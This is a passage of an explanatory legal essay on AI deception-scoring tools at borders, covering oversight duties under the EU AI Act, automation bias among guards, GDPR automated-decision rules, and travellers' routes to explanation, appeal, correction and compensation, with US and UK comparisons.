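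Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before using it. The developer's duties, by contrast, are fully harmonised across the EU. If this is right, a government could require its own border agency to run a trial at a real crossing, but would have much less freedom to require one from the company that sells the tool.

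Once the system is running, *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The agency must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people it is using the system on them (police use follows separate rules). If the agency has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the supervising authority and suspend use.

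"Necessary support" is the phrase that matters most to a guard with a long queue. A generous reading includes enough time to question a score, but an agency could read it as requiring only a help desk. The duty to suspend has a different weakness because it depends on what the agency knows. Article 26 does not expressly require random checks on cleared travellers, so an agency may never learn of those it wrongly cleared.

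### The guard's own duties

An individual guard's duties come from the law on border checks, chiefly the Schengen Borders Code, and not from the AI Act. The Code requires guards to respect travellers' dignity, act proportionately and not discriminate.

The Code also limits what a guard can do with a red result. He may refuse entry only on grounds the Code lists, such as a missing visa or an unexplained purpose of stay, and he must state the precise reasons. A high deception score is not a listed ground. To turn away the student with the red result, he would have to find that she failed one of the ordinary conditions, which would be difficult because she has valid papers and a confirmed course. But he needs no comparable ground to send her to secondary inspection, so this is the decision where the law does least to stop him from acting on a weak score.

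A green result from a deception detector doesn't release a border guard from any legal duties. The Schengen Borders Code requires a thorough check of visitors from outside the EU, including their documents and the length of earlier stays. A guard who waves through a traveller whose passport stamps show an overstay has neglected that duty, even if the system gave a green result.

### A register closed to the public

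Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database before they start, and may not use a system that its developer has failed to register. The public can read the entries for most systems. Entries for border control, migration and policing go into a closed section. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see that section.

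Even they will find little there. *Annex II*, the civil liberties group Statewatch's annotated copy of the list before the 2026 amendment, shows which items border systems may leave out. A border agency registers its name, its contact details and a link to the developer's entry. It does not have to include the summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments that other public bodies provide. The developer leaves out the description of what data the system uses and how it works. If an agency tests a tool under real conditions, the entry omits the summary of the test plan.

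Some secrecy may be justified, because smugglers could study a description of the signals a tool measures. It is less clear how a summary of the agency's conclusions about discrimination would help them. The closed register also would not have helped AlgorithmWatch in its long search for the results of the iBorderCtrl pilots.

### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. For systems on the high-risk list, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027.

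A system that was on the market before that date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Components of the EU's own large databases, such as the one behind its travel authorisations, have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

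Under the amendment's preamble, one unit is enough to secure the later deadline for a whole model. Suppose a developer delivers its first interview kiosk to a border agency on 1 November 2027. The agency could keep installing identical kiosks, and neither it nor the developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. A rival whose first kiosk arrived on 3 December 2027 would have to comply at once. The developer of the older kiosk would have a reason not to improve it, because a significant change to the design ends the exemption. It is unclear whether retraining the network on a better sample of travellers would count as a significant change.

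Although the amendment does not postpone the rule on registration, it does postpone the article that makes a system high-risk, so a border agency will probably have nothing to register until December 2027.

Until then, an agency with a deception tool has to observe the Act's bans and a general duty to educate its staff about AI. The amendment weakened that duty too. Organisations once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they must take measures to support it and need not guarantee any particular level. Research and laboratory testing are outside the Act. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exclusion does not extend to tests under real-world conditions, so an agency could not avoid the Act by calling a pilot with real travellers research.

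### Who must prevent automation bias

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name one. The article requires the developer to keep people aware of the bias, although the agency controls many of its causes, such as the guard's workload and training.

Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by interpretation. Article 26 requires the agency to give its overseers the necessary training and support, and they argue that what is necessary should depend on the risks identified in Article 14. The agency would then also have to make guards aware of automation bias, as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading possible and plausible. The reading is also sensible, but an agency could reply that the legislators named the bias in Article 14 and not in Article 26, and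 no court has settled the point.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a developer cannot meet this duty just by printing a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is ineffective. Skitka's experiment with the word "Verify" supports them. They also point out that some of the best remedies, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, so a rule about awareness has the wrong focus.

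A stricter rule could make guards dismiss all of the tool's results. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this risk and suggest that the Act accepts it, because the Act is concerned with people wrongly following a machine, not with people wrongly rejecting one. That preference is easy to defend when a deception score flags a traveller, because most flagged travellers are truthful. Disbelieving clearances has a greater drawback, since it leads to further checks on people who are almost all honest.

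Enforcement may be the hardest part. A breach of Article 14 can bring a heavy fine, but it would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could serve as evidence that the developer or agency failed in its duty. That conclusion seems premature, because the bias also affects trained specialists working under good conditions. Moreover, a single decision almost never reveals the bias, as Marek's and Anna's outwardly identical referrals showed. A court also cannot compare the decision with the correct one if nobody learned whether the traveller lied.

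They conclude that courts will have to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps might show, for instance, that a guard routinely decided within four seconds of seeing the colour. The evidence would be much better if agencies recorded each guard's judgement before he saw the score, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions this.

Laux and Ruschemeier would like the official technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. The wording will matter because developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore have no official standard yet for designing a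 screen that doesn't mislead a guard.

### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Agencies have usually assumed that this rule does not apply when a human, such as a guard, makes the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU weakened that assumption in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a lender then turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In this case, lenders refused applicants with a poor score almost every time.

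This test depends on how heavily people rely on a score in practice. The Polish caseworkers who changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles seem rather similar to SCHUFA's lenders, but reviewers who discard most of the matches in airline bookings do not. A border agency that ordered its guards to refuse everyone with a red result would almost certainly be making automated decisions, even if a guard signed each refusal.

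It is less clear whether Article 22 covers referrals. Ilona, who must send every flagged traveller to secondary inspection, adds no judgment of her own to the score, but the article applies only if the effect on the traveller is significant. A five-minute delay would hardly qualify, though a four-hour delay and a missed connection might. No ruling on a deception score settles where the line falls. It is also unclear how Article 22 applies when the score leads to a search and the search produces the ground for refusal. A court that looked at the whole process, as Laux and Ruschemeier say the Court did in SCHUFA, might find that the score had determined much of the outcome.

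They also conclude that an agency can meet every requirement of Articles 14 and 26, with trained guards who know about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if those guards nearly always follow the score. They think the agency will normally be solely responsible for those decisions under the GDPR, because a developer that only supplies the tool has no influence over the data the agency processes with it.

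Under the ruling, EU or national law may still authorise automated decisions if it also protects the people affected. A separate directive has a similar rule for the police. But a government would have to legislate openly for decisions by lie detector, which is politically harder than buying a tool that only advises.

### What a manual review has to involve

The Court of Justice set its most specific conditions for human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), where it accepted the automated screening of airline passengers.

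Countries must give reviewers clear and objective criteria and make sure those reviewers can judge whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If the review finds no reasonable grounds for suspicion, the reviewer must not pass the match on. Reviewers must keep records so that others can check whether the work was lawful. Where the reviewer and the program disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

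The judgment also forbids self-learning systems, which can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human review. The Court was concerned that nobody could then explain why the program had picked out a particular passenger, which would make the result very hard to challenge.

This reasoning concerns a directive on passenger records and doesn't directly bind an agency that scores interviews. If a court applied it to deception scores, few of the designs described so far would pass. iBorderCtrl's developers trained its network in advance, so it might satisfy the literal rule against self-teaching, but that would not help a guard explain its results. The requirement of independent grounds would be harder to meet. A guard who has only a red light and a truthful traveller has nothing to review, and under the passenger rules he would have to take no further action.

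### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The closest is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide human oversight. Officials can waive these requirements, and a later administration can withdraw the memorandum without Congress's approval. An agency might also argue that a deception score is one factor among several and so not a principal basis for the decision, an argument that would fail under the EU's classification.

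American constitutional law gives travellers little protection at the border. The Supreme Court allows routine border searches without any suspicion, so an officer who opens a suitcase because of a worthless score has broken no rule. But the Court required reasonable suspicion for prolonged detention in *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985), where officers held a woman for many hours to find out whether she had swallowed drugs. A flag that raises the chance of a lie from 1 to 3 per cent seems far too weak to meet that standard alone, though this remains untested. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors, but the statute exempts government and protects employees, not travellers.

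Britain has no general AI statute and relies on data protection and equality law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and organisations judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in SCHUFA, but that ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts. Classing a decision as automated has milder consequences than in the EU, because the 2025 Act generally permits automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

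Equality law may give British travellers better protection. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court agreed that having an officer check every match was an important safeguard, but held that it did not satisfy the force's equality duty, partly because people make mistakes too. The manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse the force either. On that reasoning, a British border agency could not have relied on its guards to notice bias in a network trained on 22 white Europeans and ten other people.

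### Duties and gaps

The table lists the duties of guards, agencies and developers under EU law once the high-risk rules apply. It leaves out the traveller's rights to an explanation, an appeal and damages.

| Matter | Developer | Agency | Guard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Document the expected accuracy | Monitor the tool in use | No specific duty | No express duty to measure error rates or the base rate at the crossing itself |
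| Automation bias | Enable guards to stay aware of it | Provide competent, trained and supported staff | No specific duty | The agency controls workload and blame, but the Act names the bias only in the developer's article |
| Overriding a score | Make it possible | Give guards the authority | Refuse entry only on listed grounds, with reasons | No express protection for a guard whose reasonable override turns out badly |
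| Secondary inspection | No specific duty | Assess the effect on rights beforehand | Act proportionately and without discrimination | A weak flag can be enough for a referral |
| Cleared travellers | No specific duty | Make sure that ordinary checks take place | Check documents whatever the score | No express duty to look for wrong clearances |
| Automated decisions | Usually none, if it only supplies the tool | Comply with the GDPR | No specific duty | Unclear when a referral is significant enough to count |
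| Openness | Register the system | Register its use and inform travellers | No specific duty | The public cannot see the entries, and the agency's assessments are not in them |
| Penalties | Heavy fines | Each country decides whether public bodies can be fined | Discipline under national law | The guard may face a penalty where his agency faces none |

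## Explanation, appeal and compensation after an error

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A regulator can fine a border agency, and a supervisor can discipline a guard, without hearing from any traveller. But they see few individual mistakes, and a truthful traveller who is flagged knows best that the flag was wrong. It therefore matters a good deal whether she can start the accountability process herself.

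Suppose a guard refuses entry to the student with valid papers and a red result, and she misses her summer course. To put this right, she has to find out that software scored her, learn how the score affected the decision, appeal, get the record corrected and claim compensation for her losses, and she can fail at any step.

### Finding out about the score

iBorderCtrl's travellers knew that an avatar was questioning them, but The Intercept reported that those refused entry would mostly never know whether the test had contributed. Its reporter got her result under European data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, including data it has generated itself. From December 2027, agencies will also have to tell travellers when they use a high-risk system on them. The student must still think to ask for her score, and EU or national law can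 restrict access for reasons such as public security.

The best-documented American case concerns a watch list, not a deception score. In January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to board a flight in San Francisco. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly list, and police handcuffed and held her for about two hours. *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), a Ninth Circuit appeal ruling, explains that an FBI agent had misread a form on which he was supposed to tick the lists she should be kept off, and had instead ticked the ones he wanted her on.

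Ibrahim applied for redress that March. Almost a year later, officials replied that they had corrected any records that needed it, but did not say whether hers were among them. She had sued by then, and the government did not admit the mistake until 2013.

The Department of Homeland Security replaced that procedure in 2007 with its Travel Redress Inquiry Program, which by law must be timely and fair. The new process was no more open at first. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ayman Latif v. Eric Holder, Jr* (2012), American citizens and permanent residents had complained through the programme, but officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the no-fly list. OC Weekly's *American placed on FBI’s no-fly list and tortured overseas wins appeal* reports that in 2015 the department told one man only that he might be a threat. After he sued, officials took him off the list without explanation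 and argued that there was nothing left to decide. A traveller with a red result could complain to the same programme, but she would have little reason to expect the reply to mention her score.

### Getting an explanation

The leading European ruling on explaining automated decisions came from a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's software had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

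In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (available from BAILII) that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

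This kind of explanation suits credit scores better than deception scores. Someone who learns that an old debt lowered her credit rating can show that she paid it. The student might learn that an average of 0.06 on one question counted as deceptive and that 0.04 would not have, but she can hardly dispute how her eyelids moved. An explanation of her own result also might not include her best argument, that about 97 per cent of the people flagged at that crossing are truthful.

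The right also covers only automated decisions, though a score counts as one if the decision-maker draws on it strongly. If the guard gave real weight to other evidence, the traveller would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires an agency that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person decided. But the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which a short secondary inspection may not have, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The agency also gives the explanation itself, so Article 86 provides no independent check if the guard says he would have refused her anyway.

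AlgoSoc expects the right to an explanation to have limited practical effect because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's original starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so travellers will probably have to wait until then to use it.

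Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, argue that people cannot contest an AI system's output without a clear statement of reasons. Ibrahim's experience supports their argument. When she applied in 2009 for a visa to attend her own case, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" beside a ticked box. The court later had to order the government to tell her which provision it had applied.

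### Appealing against a refusal

Under the Schengen Borders Code, a traveller refused entry to the Schengen area must receive a standard form stating the precise reasons. She can appeal under national law, and the guard must give her contact details for finding a representative. But the refusal takes effect immediately, even if she appeals. The student would be on her way home before anyone considered her case, and the decision might come after her course had ended.

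She might also have to appeal before she knew about the score. In Finland, according to the European Migration Network's *Effective appeals against entry refusal decisions (borders)*, she would have 30 days to appeal to an administrative court. An agency normally has a month to answer a request for personal data and can take two months longer if the request is complex. If she asked for her file on the day of the refusal, the answer could lawfully arrive after her appeal deadline.

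The score's influence may also not show on the form. A guard cannot write "high deception score", because that is not a ground for refusal, but he might write that the traveller had not justified the purpose of her stay. The influence is even easier to hide in visa refusals, because the form in Ny i Danmark's *Annex 25a* has a box for reasonable doubts about the reliability of the applicant's statements. A consulate could tick it because of a voice analysis without mentioning the software.

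A court may then defer to the official. In Principle's *Denial of entry is just the start of problems* reports that Polish administrative courts treat a border guard's own finding that a document is forged as reliable. There are good reasons to trust a trained officer about a forged visa, which he can examine himself. But if courts also trusted his doubts about a traveller's honesty, they might be relying on a deception score that led him to those doubts.

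Governments can also withhold evidence for security reasons. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Security concerns don’t trump basic procedural rights* describes the case of ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen whom the UK refused to readmit. Government-appointed advocates saw more of the evidence than he did but could not discuss it with him. The Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that he must at least be told the essence of the grounds for refusing him. But ZZ had the free movement rights of an EU citizen, while the student comes from outside the EU.

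Travellers whom guards delay but eventually admit have the weakest position. Mohamad Zakaria, a permanent resident of Sweden, was changing planes in Riga in 2010 when guards inspected his refugee travel document, in his view offensively. They let him in, but he had missed his connection. He claimed 7,000 lats (about €10,000), and the Latvian courts disagreed about whether any of them could hear the claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber), 17 January 2013. Mohamad Zakaria* (2013) that the Code requires an appeal only against refusals of entry. Countries must still provide a remedy when guards violate people's rights under the Code, such as the right to respect for their dignity. But a traveller who goes through a four-hour secondary inspection after a wrong flag has no right under the Code to appeal against it, even though a wrong flag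 is much more likely to lead to such an inspection than to a refusal.

In the United States, an immigration officer who concludes that a visitor has lied about something material can often order her removal without a hearing. Courts rarely review visa refusals by consulates. A deception score could therefore do more damage there than in Europe, because the officer's belief that the visitor lied may itself be the legal ground for removing her.

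### Correcting the record

If the student wins her appeal, she is entitled to have the refusal corrected in the EU's entry and exit database. Data protection law also lets her ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, but it is unclear how this applies to a deception score. The agency could reply that its record is accurate, since the software did give her a red result. She could at least ask it to add a statement that the result was wrong.

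A traveller may not know about every copy of her details. According to In Principle, Polish officials do not tell a traveller when they add her to the national register of unwanted foreigners. She cannot appeal against the entry, but she can ask for it to be corrected if she finds out about it.

Ibrahim's case shows how quickly officials can take the results of a mistaken entry as evidence that it was right. Weeks after the agent's error, a State Department official was working through a pile of visas to revoke, including hers. He wrote that the files contained almost no damaging information, but that he would treat the opening of an investigation as enough to suggest the holder might be ineligible. Officials later added her to lists they shared with Canada and Australia. Similarly, a guard who reads "previously referred for suspected deception" in a student's file may not realise that the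 only evidence was a red light.

In 2014 a judge ordered the government to remove the agent's mistake from all its watch lists and records. The government had conceded that Ibrahim was never a threat, but by 2019 it still had not allowed her to return. It had put her back in its central terrorism database under a secret exception to the usual standard.

### Who pays

In Europe, the student's most realistic option is to claim against the state. She can claim compensation under the GDPR if the agency broke data protection law and this caused her loss, and national law may allow other claims. But a wrong flag does not prove that anyone broke the law, because the tool will flag some truthful travellers even if the agency follows every rule. She might therefore have no claim even though she suffered a loss.

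Suing the guard is usually harder. In Germany, for example, the state is liable in an official's place and can recover the money from him only if he acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This protects the guard from financial ruin over one mistake and gives the traveller a defendant who can pay. It also means a successful claim may have no consequences for the guard unless his agency acts.

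The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They let people claim against a developer without proving negligence, but only for certain kinds of harm, chiefly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A missed course or a humiliating search does not normally qualify, so the student would have to show under national law that the developer was at fault and that its fault caused the guard's decision.

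The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and did so later that year.

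The student may have lost less than it seems, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm that follows from a person's own assessment when the AI system has only supplied information or advice. The reasoning was that tracing such harm to a human act is no harder than in a case without AI. A guard who refuses entry after seeing a red result fits this description closely, so the human decision that developers present as the traveller's safeguard could have kept the student's claim outside the directive. The reasoning is doubtful for deception scores, because it can be very hard to find out how much the advice influenced the guard.

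American law is stricter about suing officers personally. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and then retaliated when he complained. The Court refused to let him sue the agent for damages over the alleged constitutional violations. It rejected the force claim for two independent reasons: such lawsuits might affect national security, and the agency had its own grievance procedure, which counted as an alternative even though no court reviews the outcome.

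That procedure had led to a year-long investigation and no action against the agent. The ACLU of Florida's *Four things to know about the Supreme Court’s ruling* objects that a non-binding complaint process does not adequately replace damages. The objection is persuasive if the aim is to compensate for a loss. But the Court saw these lawsuits only as a way to deter officials, and held that Congress should decide whether a remedy is good enough.

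The student could instead bring a claim against the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers some wrongs by federal employees. The innkeeper tried this too, and the agency denied his claim. The Act also excludes claims over many policy choices, which might include the choice of a threshold.

Ibrahim received money only from settlements with local agencies and other non-federal defendants. Her judgment against the federal government brought corrections and information. Her lawyers had worked without pay in the hope of recovering their fees, and the trial judge cut their claim by almost 90 per cent before the appeal court ordered a recalculation. A traveller who has lost an afternoon or the price of a course would struggle to find a firm willing to work on those terms.

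### Commercial secrecy and the Breyer case

To show that an agency or a developer was at fault, the student would need to know how well the tool works in general. Patrick Breyer, later a member of the European Parliament, asked the Research Executive Agency, the EU body that managed iBorderCtrl's funding, for such information about the project. In January 2019 the agency released parts of some documents and withheld the rest. Researchers at the Hermes Center in Milan also requested documents and received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out.

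Breyer sued, and DeBandt's *Breyer Case* explains that the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal in 2021. The court found that the agency had not fully examined his request for documents about the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the partners carried it out. But it accepted that releasing information in some of the documents would harm the partners' commercial interests.

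On appeal, Breyer argued that the public's interest in disclosure outweighed those commercial interests, which he did not dispute. His reasons were that public money had paid for the whole project, its scientific basis was in doubt and the technology could affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023, holding that public funding may create a real interest in disclosure but is too general a reason to override commercial secrecy.

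The Court of Justice still agreed with Breyer on one point. It held that the General Court was wrong to rely on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights, because having that duty does not show that they fulfilled it. The error did not change the result, but the court's finding could help the next person who makes a similar request.

A flagged traveller has a stronger position than Breyer, who was asking as a member of the public. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court held that an organisation cannot refuse to explain an automated decision just because the explanation contains trade secrets. It must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The student might therefore learn more about her own result than Breyer could about the project, but she might not get the pilot results or the developer's error rates, which she needs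 to show that a guard should never have relied on the tool.

### When the system clears a liar

A truthful traveller who is wrongly flagged has a reason to complain, but a liar whom the tool clears has good reason to keep quiet. If he later hurts somebody, the victim will usually not know that a border guard had seen a result clearing him.

Investigators examine a mistaken clearance, if at all, after it has led to harm. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 examined how the hijackers had entered the United States and heard from Jose Melendez-Perez, an inspector in Orlando who had turned away another suspected plotter that August. The man had no return ticket and would not say who was meeting him. Without the attacks, few people outside the immigration service would have had reason to study the admissions or the refusal.

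Inquiries of this kind examine the one clearance that ended in disaster and not the thousands of similar ones that were correct, so an ordinary decision can look reckless. If a guard had put the chance that a cleared traveller was lying at a third of 1 per cent, his estimate would not be wrong just because this traveller turned out to be a murderer. The inquiry can still fairly ask whether he skipped a check that would have exposed the lie.

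The evidence may be gone by the time an error is discovered. The AI Act requires agencies to keep a system's logs for at least six months, and data protection law discourages them from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A visitor allowed to stay for 90 days could overstay by another 90 before anyone looked for him. That would be about six months after his interview, when the agency might lawfully delete the record of it.

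Victims would also find it hard to sue. Under European human rights law, a state can be responsible for failing to prevent a killing if its officials knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate threat to someone's life. A green result would help the agency argue that its officials had no reason to know of the threat.

### Records for investigating a mistake

After either a false positive or a false negative, an investigator has to work out whether the guard gave the score too much weight or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The investigator cannot tell this from the outcome, or from a file that records only a "red" score and the decision "refused".

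| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact score and the threshold | How strong the evidence was, since a score just above the threshold deserves little weight |
| The software version | Which error rates applied that day, and whether an update had changed them |
| What the screen showed, and when | Whether the guard saw a number or only a colour, and whether he saw it before meeting the traveller |
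| The guard's own notes, with times | What he thought before he saw the score, and which other evidence he checked |
| The queue length and the number of staff | Whether he had time to question the result |
| The instructions in force | Whether he chose to follow the score or had to |

Suppose a guard clears a traveller four seconds after a green result appears, without opening the travel history that would have revealed an earlier overstay. The guard may have shown automation bias, or he may hurry everybody through. The investigator should compare how often he opens the history for travellers with a green result and for those without a score, when the queue is equally long. If he opens it for 40 per cent of those with a green result and 90 per cent of those without a score, the green result has probably changed what he does. If he opens it for 40 per cent of both groups, haste or habit is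 a better explanation.

A court-appointed expert in the Austrian credit case wanted a comparison of the same kind, and thought the customer could check her score only if she had a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after it. To check a deception score this way, the investigator would need to see other travellers' files, so a court or an independent authority would have to make the comparison and protect the travellers' identities.

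The queue length may also show who was responsible for the haste. The Schengen Borders Code allows the officer in command to relax checks temporarily, but only when unforeseeable events make the wait excessive and the crossing has used all its staff and resources. If the officer gave such an order, the guard can cite it. If the queue was just as long every Saturday, it was foreseeable, and the agency should have provided more staff.

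Notes are the least reliable of these records, because a guard who expects an inquiry can write them to protect himself. Tamás, who refers flagged travellers even though he believes them, might write "evasive answers" to justify a referral he made out of fear of blame. If the system locks the note before showing the score, a guard will find it much harder to adapt the note to the result.

The Code requires governments to report refusals every year by ground, nationality and type of border, but not to record whether software had scored the traveller. If governments recorded this too, a sudden rise in refusals after an agency introduced a deception tool would at least be visible.

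The agency holds nearly all of this evidence and may be the body at fault. TRESSPASS's *D9.9 Ethical Guidelines for Decision Makers* (2021), written for iBorderCtrl's successor project, treats independent oversight as a precondition for risk-based border checks. It recommends redress for both EU and non-EU citizens, and control bodies with the power to punish misconduct. Such a body could open a case without waiting for a complaint, and most wrong clearances would otherwise never be investigated.
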